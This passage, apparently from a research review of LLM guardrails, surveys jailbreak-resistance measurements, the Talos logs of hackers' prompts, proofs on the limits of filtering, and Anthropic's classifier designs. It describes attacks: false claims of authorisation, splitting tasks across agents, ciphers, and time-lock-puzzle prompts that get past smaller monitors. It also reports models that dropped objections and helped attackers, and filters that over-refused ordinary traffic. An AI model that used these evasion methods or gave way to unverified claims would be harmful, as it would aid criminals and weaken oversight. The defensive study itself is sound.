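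Protection varies by subject too. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI, where Davies leads the team of test attackers, offers two explanations: some of the extra monitoring covers only one type of harm, and subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. A company that buys a general-purpose guardrail for fraud or hacking requests therefore shouldn't expect the protection the best-known laboratories achieve for biology.

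More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI found that a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. Resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. Prompt Guard 2 missed the encoded requests in BELLS-O, so it would have this problem when guarding a model that can decode them.

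Measuring protection in hours has its own limitations. The times depend on who is attacking, and AISI's specialists have more practice than almost anyone else. Once an expert has spent seven hours developing a jailbreak, anyone who receives it can use it without repeating that work, until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer is not the same as risk, since the answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

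Automation also makes human time harder to interpret. The experts in the biological-weapon test above used software to send most of their requests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool can reduce the working time per system even when the safeguards haven't changed. Later figures still suggest that the strongest systems take hours rather than minutes to jailbreak. The Indian Express reports that AISI's team needed about six hours in 2026 to obtain hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

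In July 2026, FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the layered-filter study, announced a measure expressed in money, which can include the cost of computing. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

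| Model | Cost of finding one universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 249 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | none |

The $14,200 was spent on a search that failed, so it shows only that this method would need more money. FAR.AI calls the test a floor for safeguards because it uses only known techniques. The test is closer to a large static test than to the work of AISI's experts. The zeros show that an attacker with a library of published methods would probably fail on those two models, but they don't show how long an expert with a new idea would need. The table covers whole systems, including safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from separate classifiers.

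The gap between the models also matters because an attacker who needs a harmful answer usually doesn't care which model it comes from. If two models give similarly useful answers, the attacker only has to jailbreak the easier one, and a better guardrail on the other mostly moves the attacker to that easier model.

### Prompts from real attackers

Researchers who build attacks for a living may not resemble the people who misuse models. Better evidence about those people appeared in August 2026, when Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*. The study examines hackers' prompts and other files from computers that ran AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios reports that the hackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

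Talos found that users most often simply claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, while others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Some saved a general claim of authorisation in the tool's memory so that they didn't need to repeat it in each session. Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection across all the models and platforms it saw.

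The models objected in several cases, but often too late or not firmly enough. One person asked for a tool to overload websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to object when the conversation pointed to a network of almost 2,000 Android TVs, but it had already built the basic tool. Another person was sending bulk email to addresses from other companies' customer lists. The model called this close to phishing, then withdrew its objection when the sender claimed that the recipients were his own former users. Talos found evidence that contradicted the claim.

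In other cases, models frequently told users who asked for tests of a company's systems to supply proof of authorisation first, and one model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission. In other sessions with the same user, a short statement that he owned the site was enough to start an attack. One Spanish-speaking hacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

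These cases are difficult for a separate guardrail because the text doesn't show whether the user is authorised. "Check my server for weaknesses" reads the same whether or not the user owns the server. An attack detector has no disguised wording to recognise, and none of the four attack classes that Microsoft lists for Prompt Shields, for example, describes a false claim of ownership. A content detector may recognise the subject, but security professionals send the same requests every day, so lowering its threshold would block them as well as criminals. Nick Biasini of Talos similarly told Axios that models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

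Training a guardrail on more ciphers, optimised strings and elaborate role-play would therefore do little about the misuse in these logs. The measures that would help depend on the product. A bank's customer-service chatbot never needs to help with an attack on a server, so its operator can block the whole subject without checking who is asking, provided that the filter has a category for it. The provider of a coding assistant can't do this, and needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or proof that the target's owner has agreed to the test.

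Some of the hackers also divided their work so that no single request revealed its purpose. The most developed example was Hephaestus, a system that ran intrusions through more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles. No agent had the full plan, and Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. This is similar to a multi-turn jailbreak but harder to detect, because the pieces are in different sessions and even a filter that checks an entire conversation would receive only one of them. To detect the attack, an operator would have to connect activity across several sessions or accounts.

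The evidence about separate guardrails is indirect. Talos uses "guardrails" for anything that might stop a request, including a model's own refusals. Most of the objections it describes are explanations by the model, so they probably come from safety training. Talos doesn't report running the prompts through products such as Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which might have flagged some of them.

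The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, although some were skilled at other parts of their work, so more cautious groups may be missing. Google, which can observe misuse of Gemini as its provider, describes state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and China using it for tasks from reconnaissance to stealing data. The tools that Talos studied are mostly for programming, so the logs contain a lot about hacking and fraud but are little help in judging attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. Talos also acknowledges that some users who claimed to be doing security tests may have had permission.

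Talos doesn't report how many requests were made or what share the models refused, so its cases show that simple claims can work, but not how often. People who gave up after a refusal would have left short logs with no tools or victims to investigate, so a collection of notable cases probably underrepresents them. A safeguard could therefore stop most casual attempts and still look ineffective in these cases.

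The criminals in the logs may be able to use more elaborate jailbreaks, but they had little reason to try while simply claiming to have permission was enough. If providers began to demand proof of permission, some would probably stop, some would look for a published jailbreak that a detector might recognise, and others would move to an uncensored model, where the provider's filters don't apply.

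## What theory says about the limits of filtering

Adaptive attackers have broken many guardrails, but that could just mean nobody has built a good enough one yet. Several researchers have tried to prove that no guardrail can be good enough.

A valid proof that every guardrail has some prompt that defeats it must assume that the guardrail lets useful requests pass. Without that assumption, the proof would also cover a filter that blocks every prompt, and its conclusion would be false because no jailbreak can get through such a filter.

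### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them and extract forbidden information. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof.

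The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but a long random text has no program much shorter than itself. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a prompt x, and consider the statement

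K(x) > n.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, infinitely many of them are not printed by any of these programs. Suppose a checker could prove this for one such prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and print the prompt.

This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is 1,000,000 and the fixed part has 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it prints a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. The contradiction means the checker can never prove the statement for an n this large.

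Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement, K(x) > n, is about the length of a program, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocks every prompt containing a digit can't prove K(x) > n for any of these prompts once n is large, but it still blocks them all because it only has to find a digit. A filter that blocks everything also satisfies the theorem, and no prompt evades it. Vassilev's definition of alignment requires that the system process acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses this condition.

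The conclusion may still be true of policies about meaning, which are much harder to check than digits. A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but it relies on the same statement about program length and so has the same gap. With a maximum length, a complete list of forbidden prompts would be a perfect guardrail in principle, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to go through all possible prompts.

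*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a clearer version of the argument. It shows that, for large n, a formal system can't prove both that an interaction x complies with a policy and that its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is greater than n. But the difficulty comes only from proving that K(x) > n. A checker for the digit rule can certify any text without digits, however complex. If a checker did fail to certify some safe interactions, the result would be false alarms rather than jailbreaks.

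### Judging what a program will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns the meaning of programs. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. This matters for filtering because language models write programs, and a provider may want to block some of them, such as malware, because of what they do.

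Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the problem using Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could search for a counterexample and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture. More generally, running a program for long enough reveals any forbidden action it performs, but no amount of waiting proves that it will never perform one.

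Rice's theorem rules out a filter that blocks all harmful programs and passes all harmless ones, which is a very strict standard of usefulness. A provider willing to accept false alarms can still block all harmful programs by blocking every program it can't verify as harmless. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, without determining whether every program is harmful.

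Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Pérez-Acle finds that a time limit makes every program checkable, but a checker that is always right must run some programs for almost the whole limit. The problem was rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, which is only partly reassuring because attackers don't choose programs at random. The theorem also covers only programs and similar step-by-step instructions to a computer, so it doesn't apply to a weapon recipe in plain English.

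### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns output filters. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. They also count a coded text as harmful if the user can decode it into a harmful one. Under these assumptions, the filter must forbid either every answer or none.

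Suppose a filter forbids a set of weapon instructions and permits a bread recipe. Some reversible code turns the instructions into exactly that recipe. Because the user may know this code, the filter has to forbid the recipe too, and the same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer. The theorem therefore allows a filter to block either everything or nothing, but blocking everything would make the model useless.

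The weakness is that a code made to turn particular instructions into a bread recipe would have to contain much of the instructions already, so anyone who had the code would hardly need the model. A general-purpose cipher avoids this problem but usually produces gibberish, which a filter can block, though with some false alarms. Glukhov and colleagues also limit the result to filters that judge only the answer. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect the request for a code.

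### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Their third argument is simpler and probably matters more in practice. Malware may consist entirely of functions with ordinary uses. A user can request each function in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards, so the filter receives only harmless requests. The hackers' system Hephaestus, described above, divided its work in a similar way.

It is reasonable to assume that the model is useful, because a model that withheld anything that could be part of something harmful would have to withhold almost everything, even single letters. However, the pieces help only a user who knows how to combine them. Anyone can get all 26 letters from a chatbot, but a user would already need to know a weapon recipe to spell it out with them.

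Glukhov and colleagues show that even a filter that permits only two different answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time if it doesn't also restrict the prompts. At eight bits per character, leaking 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, which an operator would probably notice.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns instead of whether any single answer is forbidden. For a question with one correct answer, they define

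leakage = p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after using the model. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.15, while a rise from 85% to 90% gives only 0.05. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage must also make the model less useful to honest users. That includes a model that can't be jailbroken at all, because the attacker never needs a forbidden answer.

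### A filter with less computing power than its model

Companies usually choose guards much smaller than the models they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap in computing power can make an input filter fail.

They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, can't read the model's weights, and passes ordinary prompts with high probability. The last condition rules out a filter that rejects everything. They also assume that ordinary prompts are varied enough and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

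The puzzle they use starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n.

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, someone who knows only these numbers has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 gives 16 after only two squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that there is no known way to recover them from n in a reasonable time.

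In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, and the result looks like a string of random digits. The attacker then uses a language model to write an ordinary-looking prompt, with these digits in place of the random numbers the model normally uses to choose its words. The guarded model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it lets the prompt through as it would an innocent one.

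The model in the proof is specially built to do this decoding. Ball and colleagues reply that an external filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair answer to the claim that a small filter can protect any model, but it doesn't show that a particular commercial model has the weakness. Tests with encoded requests, such as those that Prompt Guard 2 missed, are better evidence of whether it does. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers inspired by the theory got past the protections of several commercial chatbots by disguising requests in a much simpler way.

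### Guards as capable as the model

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to the gap in computation between a guard and the model it protects. Ball and colleagues note that GPT-5 and Gemini are much larger than Llama Guard 4, but a guard can be at a disadvantage even against a model of its own size. If the guard classifies a 500-token prompt immediately, while the model processes the same prompt and then generates 9,500 tokens of reasoning, the model does roughly 20 times as much computation.

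The result for input filters doesn't apply to a guard with as much computing time as the model, because the guard could also solve the puzzle. The result also assumes a large gap in computing time. Typically, the model can run for t steps and the filter for only t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. With t = 1,000,000 and ε = ½, the filter has 1,000 steps. The result may therefore not cover a guard with a tenth of the model's computing power, although that guard could still run out of time on a real puzzle.

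The proof doesn't apply to such a guard, but the guard may still be insecure, and it could cost as much to run as the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) also ask who would make sure that such a powerful filter is itself safe. That worry seems less serious for a guard that can only allow or block, since a user who manipulates it gains nothing beyond access to the model. The SelfGrader experiment, in which Llama-3-8B guarded itself, suggests that a guard as capable as the model can do well against a fixed set of attacks.

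The 2025 version also proves that filters far stronger than the model can fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. Sharing a key would require a model built to cooperate with the attacker, so the result is relevant to sabotage but not to ordinary jailbreaks.

An output filter doesn't need to solve the puzzle if the model answers in plain language. Ball and colleagues have a separate result for output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so this result has little bearing on plain instructions for a weapon.

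According to theoretical work on filtering, an effective filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. A classifier that reads the model's internal state may meet part of this requirement with little extra computation, because it reuses computation the model has already done.

### Attacks that exist and attacks that people can find

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show that anyone will find it. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets past a guardrail and attackers can do no better than guess at random. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts then has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Vassilev claims only that a successful prompt exists, and says the proof gives attackers no method for constructing one.

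Ball and colleagues prove more, since their attacker can generate each harmful prompt about as quickly as an ordinary one. But this fast method works only against the model they construct. Splitting a harmful request into harmless pieces works on ordinary models, and the effort required depends on how much the attacker already knows. None of the proofs shows how much effort it takes to break a particular product. Researchers have to measure that, as AISI does in hours of expert work.

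### Which limits also apply to safety training

Vassilev counts safety training as a guardrail, so the claim and the gap in its proof apply to safety training as well as external filters. The result on computing power applies only to external filters. Ball and colleagues argue that judgement has to be part of the model, but they don't prove that safety training can provide it. They say the follow-up attack on commercial chatbots evaded safety mechanisms inside the models, whereas Quanta Magazine says it evaded filters. If Ball and colleagues are right, safety training didn't stop the attack.

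The argument about coded answers doesn't carry over directly to safety training, because the model applies the code itself and can judge the answer before encoding it. Harmless pieces are a problem for both defences, since a model that handles each conversation separately has as little reason to refuse a piece as a filter has to block it. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) also cite an earlier theorem about safety training alone: if a model has any chance of producing harmful output, however small, some prompt can make its behaviour arbitrarily bad. This again shows that an attack exists, but not how much effort it takes.

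### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev's practical advice is sound even if the proof is not. Vassilev told NIST that the goal should be to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Defenders should search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Frequent updates help, even if some weaknesses remain, because they shorten the time in which an attacker can profit from a jailbreak. If a jailbreak earns a criminal $500 a day and the operator takes 30 days to fix the weakness, the criminal can spend up to $15,000 on finding it and still break even. If the fix takes two days, the limit is $1,000.

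Attackers can spend more on finding a jailbreak if they share it. If ten criminals use the same jailbreak and each earns $500 a day, together they can afford to spend ten times as much on finding it as one could alone. Vassilev also warns that attackers soon try a weakness found in one company's system on others. Finding unknown flaws in traditional software has often required a state's resources, but a chatbot accepts ordinary language, which offers practically limitless ways to disguise a request. An attacker who wants a weapon may also accept a loss that would deter one who wants a profit, so a cost high enough to stop most fraud could still be too low to stop the most dangerous requests.

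## Classifiers built by the model's own developer

If a good filter needs about as much computing power as the model and access to its internals, the model's developer is best placed to build one. Anthropic has published the most detailed results for such filters, and they are the strongest evidence that external filtering can stop most jailbreaks, though nearly all of the figures come from Anthropic's own tests.

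### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers begin with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked subjects include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed subjects include common medicines and school chemistry.

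A version of the model without safety training then writes prompts and answers for the subjects on both lists. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, including multi-turn ones, and add a pool of harmless prompts to reduce false alarms.

They fine-tune two language models on this material, one as an input filter and one as an output filter. The input filter checks the prompt and is also trained to block requests for encoded answers, which the output filter might not be able to decode. After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for the filter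 to check all of it.

### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues tested a chemical-weapons version of the filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The main test set had 5,681 jailbreak attempts on ten questions, made with techniques the researchers had kept out of the filters' training data.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post by Anthropic, reports that the attack success rate was 86% with safety training alone and 4.4% with the filters added, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. GuardReasoner, the best guardrail in the Llama-3 experiment, stopped 43%, or about three quarters excluding the X-Teaming set. The comparison is rough because the attacks and harms were different.

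The starting rate of 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. Few of the attacks the filters blocked would therefore have failed anyway, which makes the test a better measure of prevented harm than most. But they also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may have made the filters look slightly more effective.

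The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. These filters used only the chemical-weapons rules. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic.

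They also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge, including a version with 32 worked examples. The trained filters stopped more attacks than any judge, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less, even though they were built on a smaller model. For a single narrow subject, training a filter seems to have helped more than using a more generally capable model.

### People trying to break the filters

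Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people actively took part over two months, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers that met this standard for all ten questions. No report had more than five answers that matched the full detail of an unrestricted model.

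One reported jailbreak had seemed to succeed, but only because a software error kept sending the answer for up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged it. A larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The result shows how much a very strict filter can stop, but no company could sell a chatbot that refuses so often.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a tenth of the participants' prompts through the system with different parts switched on.

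| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training rarely gave a useful answer, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filters. The fall from 14% to 0.5% is a reduction of about 96%, close to the result of the automated test.

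Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that their filters could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. But assuming independence favors the filters, because attackers can retry a failed step, and a jailbreak that works on one step will often work on the next.

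In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The successful attacks used familiar types of methods: ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection.

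The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could normally have responded to the attacks. But a well-funded group could spend far more time than the challenge's 3,700 hours.

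### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness in the first filters to the separation between the input and output filters. Some attackers scattered a request in harmless pieces through a long prompt and had the model put it together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that its meaning was clear only alongside the prompt, which the output filter didn't see.

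These disguises also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get poor instructions. But the gap between the two attacks suggests someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with a single one that reads the answer in the context of the whole conversation. The single filter was more robust but cost 50% more than the old pair. To save money, they put a smaller filter in front of it, which checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the larger one. Since the smaller filter's flags lead only to a second check, it can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

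### Signals inside the model

The final version replaces the small filter with a linear probe, which reuses the numbers that the guarded model computes while it writes. At each token t, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a_t + b),

where a_t is the list of the model's internal activations at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers average the raw scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word can't trigger the probe.

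Cunningham and colleagues also addressed a flaw in the training labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but harmful and harmless exchanges may begin in the same innocent way. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on such an opening. Their method instead gives most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as more likely to be harmful, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

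The probe adds almost no computation. By one calculation, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the raw scores of both:

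final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × filter.

If the probe gives 2 and the filter −1, the final score is 0.65. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

The next table compares the four designs. In it, an attack counts as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

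| Design | Added computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter and probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

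The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts of serious attacks are so small. If the last design were no better than the first and attempts were independent, the last design would still have had one or none of their 14 combined serious attacks about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the four designs did not all guard the same model.

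Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4 and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table's first row, refusals fell by about a third, and the designs in the second and third rows refused less than the final system. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the filters checked in the background. They flagged 500 queries per million, some of which may have been real attacks.

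No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts broke the previous two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists real-time classifiers among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6. The others include bug bounties, fixes for any jailbreaks found and a search for universal jailbreaks in public circulation. Anthropic manually vets the customers it exempts from the classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, has less extensive protections. According to the company, the risk that its models help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon is "very low but not negligible".

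The clearest comparison of results with and without classifiers comes from the hacking tests in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for two June 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect the subject and pass the task to that older model. Passing on a task inconveniences harmless users less than refusing it would. However, the tests measured hacking skill, and there is little reason to think that anyone tried to disguise the tasks. The results therefore show that the classifiers recognise open requests for hacking, which is easier than recognising jailbreaks.

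Opus 5, a later model, applies the same sequence of probe and filter to hacking requests, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust. Users can search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often intended for an attack. Vetted customers can have the blocks lifted.

The classifiers for hacking interrupted technical work at a much higher rate than the 0.05% for weapons. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that classifiers had triggered on 42% of the FrontierBench benchmark, which fell to 5% with Opus 5. He considers this a good trade, so he evidently thinks many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

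OpenAI also runs classifiers around its models. Its *Path to Astra* describes them as the middle of three layers, between the model's own refusals and later detection of abuse. Since GPT-5.6, this layer has included classifiers that read the model's activations for signs of hacking. OpenAI says the classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult, but the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave them out, so the tests measure only the model and not how much the classifiers help. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company credits the improvement to training.

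### Outside scrutiny

No independent benchmark includes these classifiers, because outside researchers can attack Claude or ChatGPT but can't send text directly to the classifier or switch it off to measure its effect. Mariaccia and colleagues wanted to compare the guardrails on the market with those of the large developers, but found the developers' guardrails closed to independent evaluation. They call for more transparency and outside audits.

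Government testers are an exception. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave researchers at AISI and its American counterpart access to models, classifiers and training data. Davies says that the AISI team found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and on OpenAI's systems and helped fix the weaknesses. AISI's published times for finding jailbreaks, including the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours, are for whole systems. This increase fits the view that classifiers make jailbreaks much slower to find, but safety training may account for part of it.

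### What a third party could copy

Developers and vendors have not tested their filters on the same attacks, so explanations for the gap between their results are partly guesswork. One likely reason is that Anthropic's filters cover a narrow subject with few harmless uses. Any vendor could build an equally narrow filter, but it would do nothing against scams or harassment, which most companies worry about more often than chemical weapons.

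The classifiers also learn the exact policy their owner wants to enforce, whereas most guardrails on the market come with their vendor's categories. A third party could copy most of Anthropic's method by writing rules for what to block and what to allow, generating examples with an open model that doesn't refuse, and fine-tuning a small filter on them. The human testing costs more, but a large vendor could afford it. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in its bounty programme and $55,000 after the public challenge.

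Only a company that runs the model itself can use a probe. That includes anyone who hosts an open model, but not a company that uses Claude or GPT through an API. An API customer can still give its guard the prompt and the answer together, and it can check every prompt with a cheap filter that passes suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. In BELLS-O, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 cost $0.02 per thousand prompts and GPT-5.2 cost $1.05. If Prompt Guard 2 passed 10% of prompts to GPT-5.2, the total would be about $0.13 per thousand. But Prompt Guard 2 would be a poor first filter because it misses encoded requests, which would then never reach the second.

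Developers can also use attacks on their own models to keep improving their filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found weaknesses in early versions of its filters, after which the company patched them and in one case restructured its safeguards. A vendor that runs its guardrail as a web service can do the same, and may learn from the traffic of many customers. A company that downloads Llama Guard has to retrain it or wait for Meta's next version. Attackers can also download Llama Guard and practise on their own copy, which they can't do with Anthropic's filters.

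Finally, a developer can act against accounts as well as messages. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and has worked on safeguards that draw on several conversations. A guardrail vendor often receives only the text, but the company that runs the chatbot usually knows which account sent it and can review accounts itself. Participants in Anthropic's tests made 198,000 attempts and found one serious attack on the final system. A single account probably couldn't make anywhere near that many attempts on a live service without being noticed.

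## How the limits of guardrails compare with those of safety training

A company that wants fewer harmful answers can add a guardrail or choose a model that refuses more reliably. How much a guardrail helps depends partly on which attacks the model's safety training already stops.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from web pages, books and code. At that stage, it will continue a request for weapon instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. In safety training, the developer shows the model harmful requests answered with refusals. People or another model then compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The trained model tends to refuse prompts that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't follow a fixed rule.

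Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) traced the failures of safety training to two weaknesses. One is that it can conflict with a model's training to follow instructions and be helpful. An attacker can exploit this conflict by writing a prompt in which refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or, in a role-play jailbreak, breaking character.

Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model may be able to answer a request in Bengali or a simple cipher even though nearly all its examples of refusals were in plain English. Wang and colleagues cite studies that found weaker refusals in languages with little training text, such as Zulu. Small filters such as Prompt Guard 2 tend to miss these requests because they can't decode them, whereas a chatbot with poor safety coverage decodes the request and answers it.

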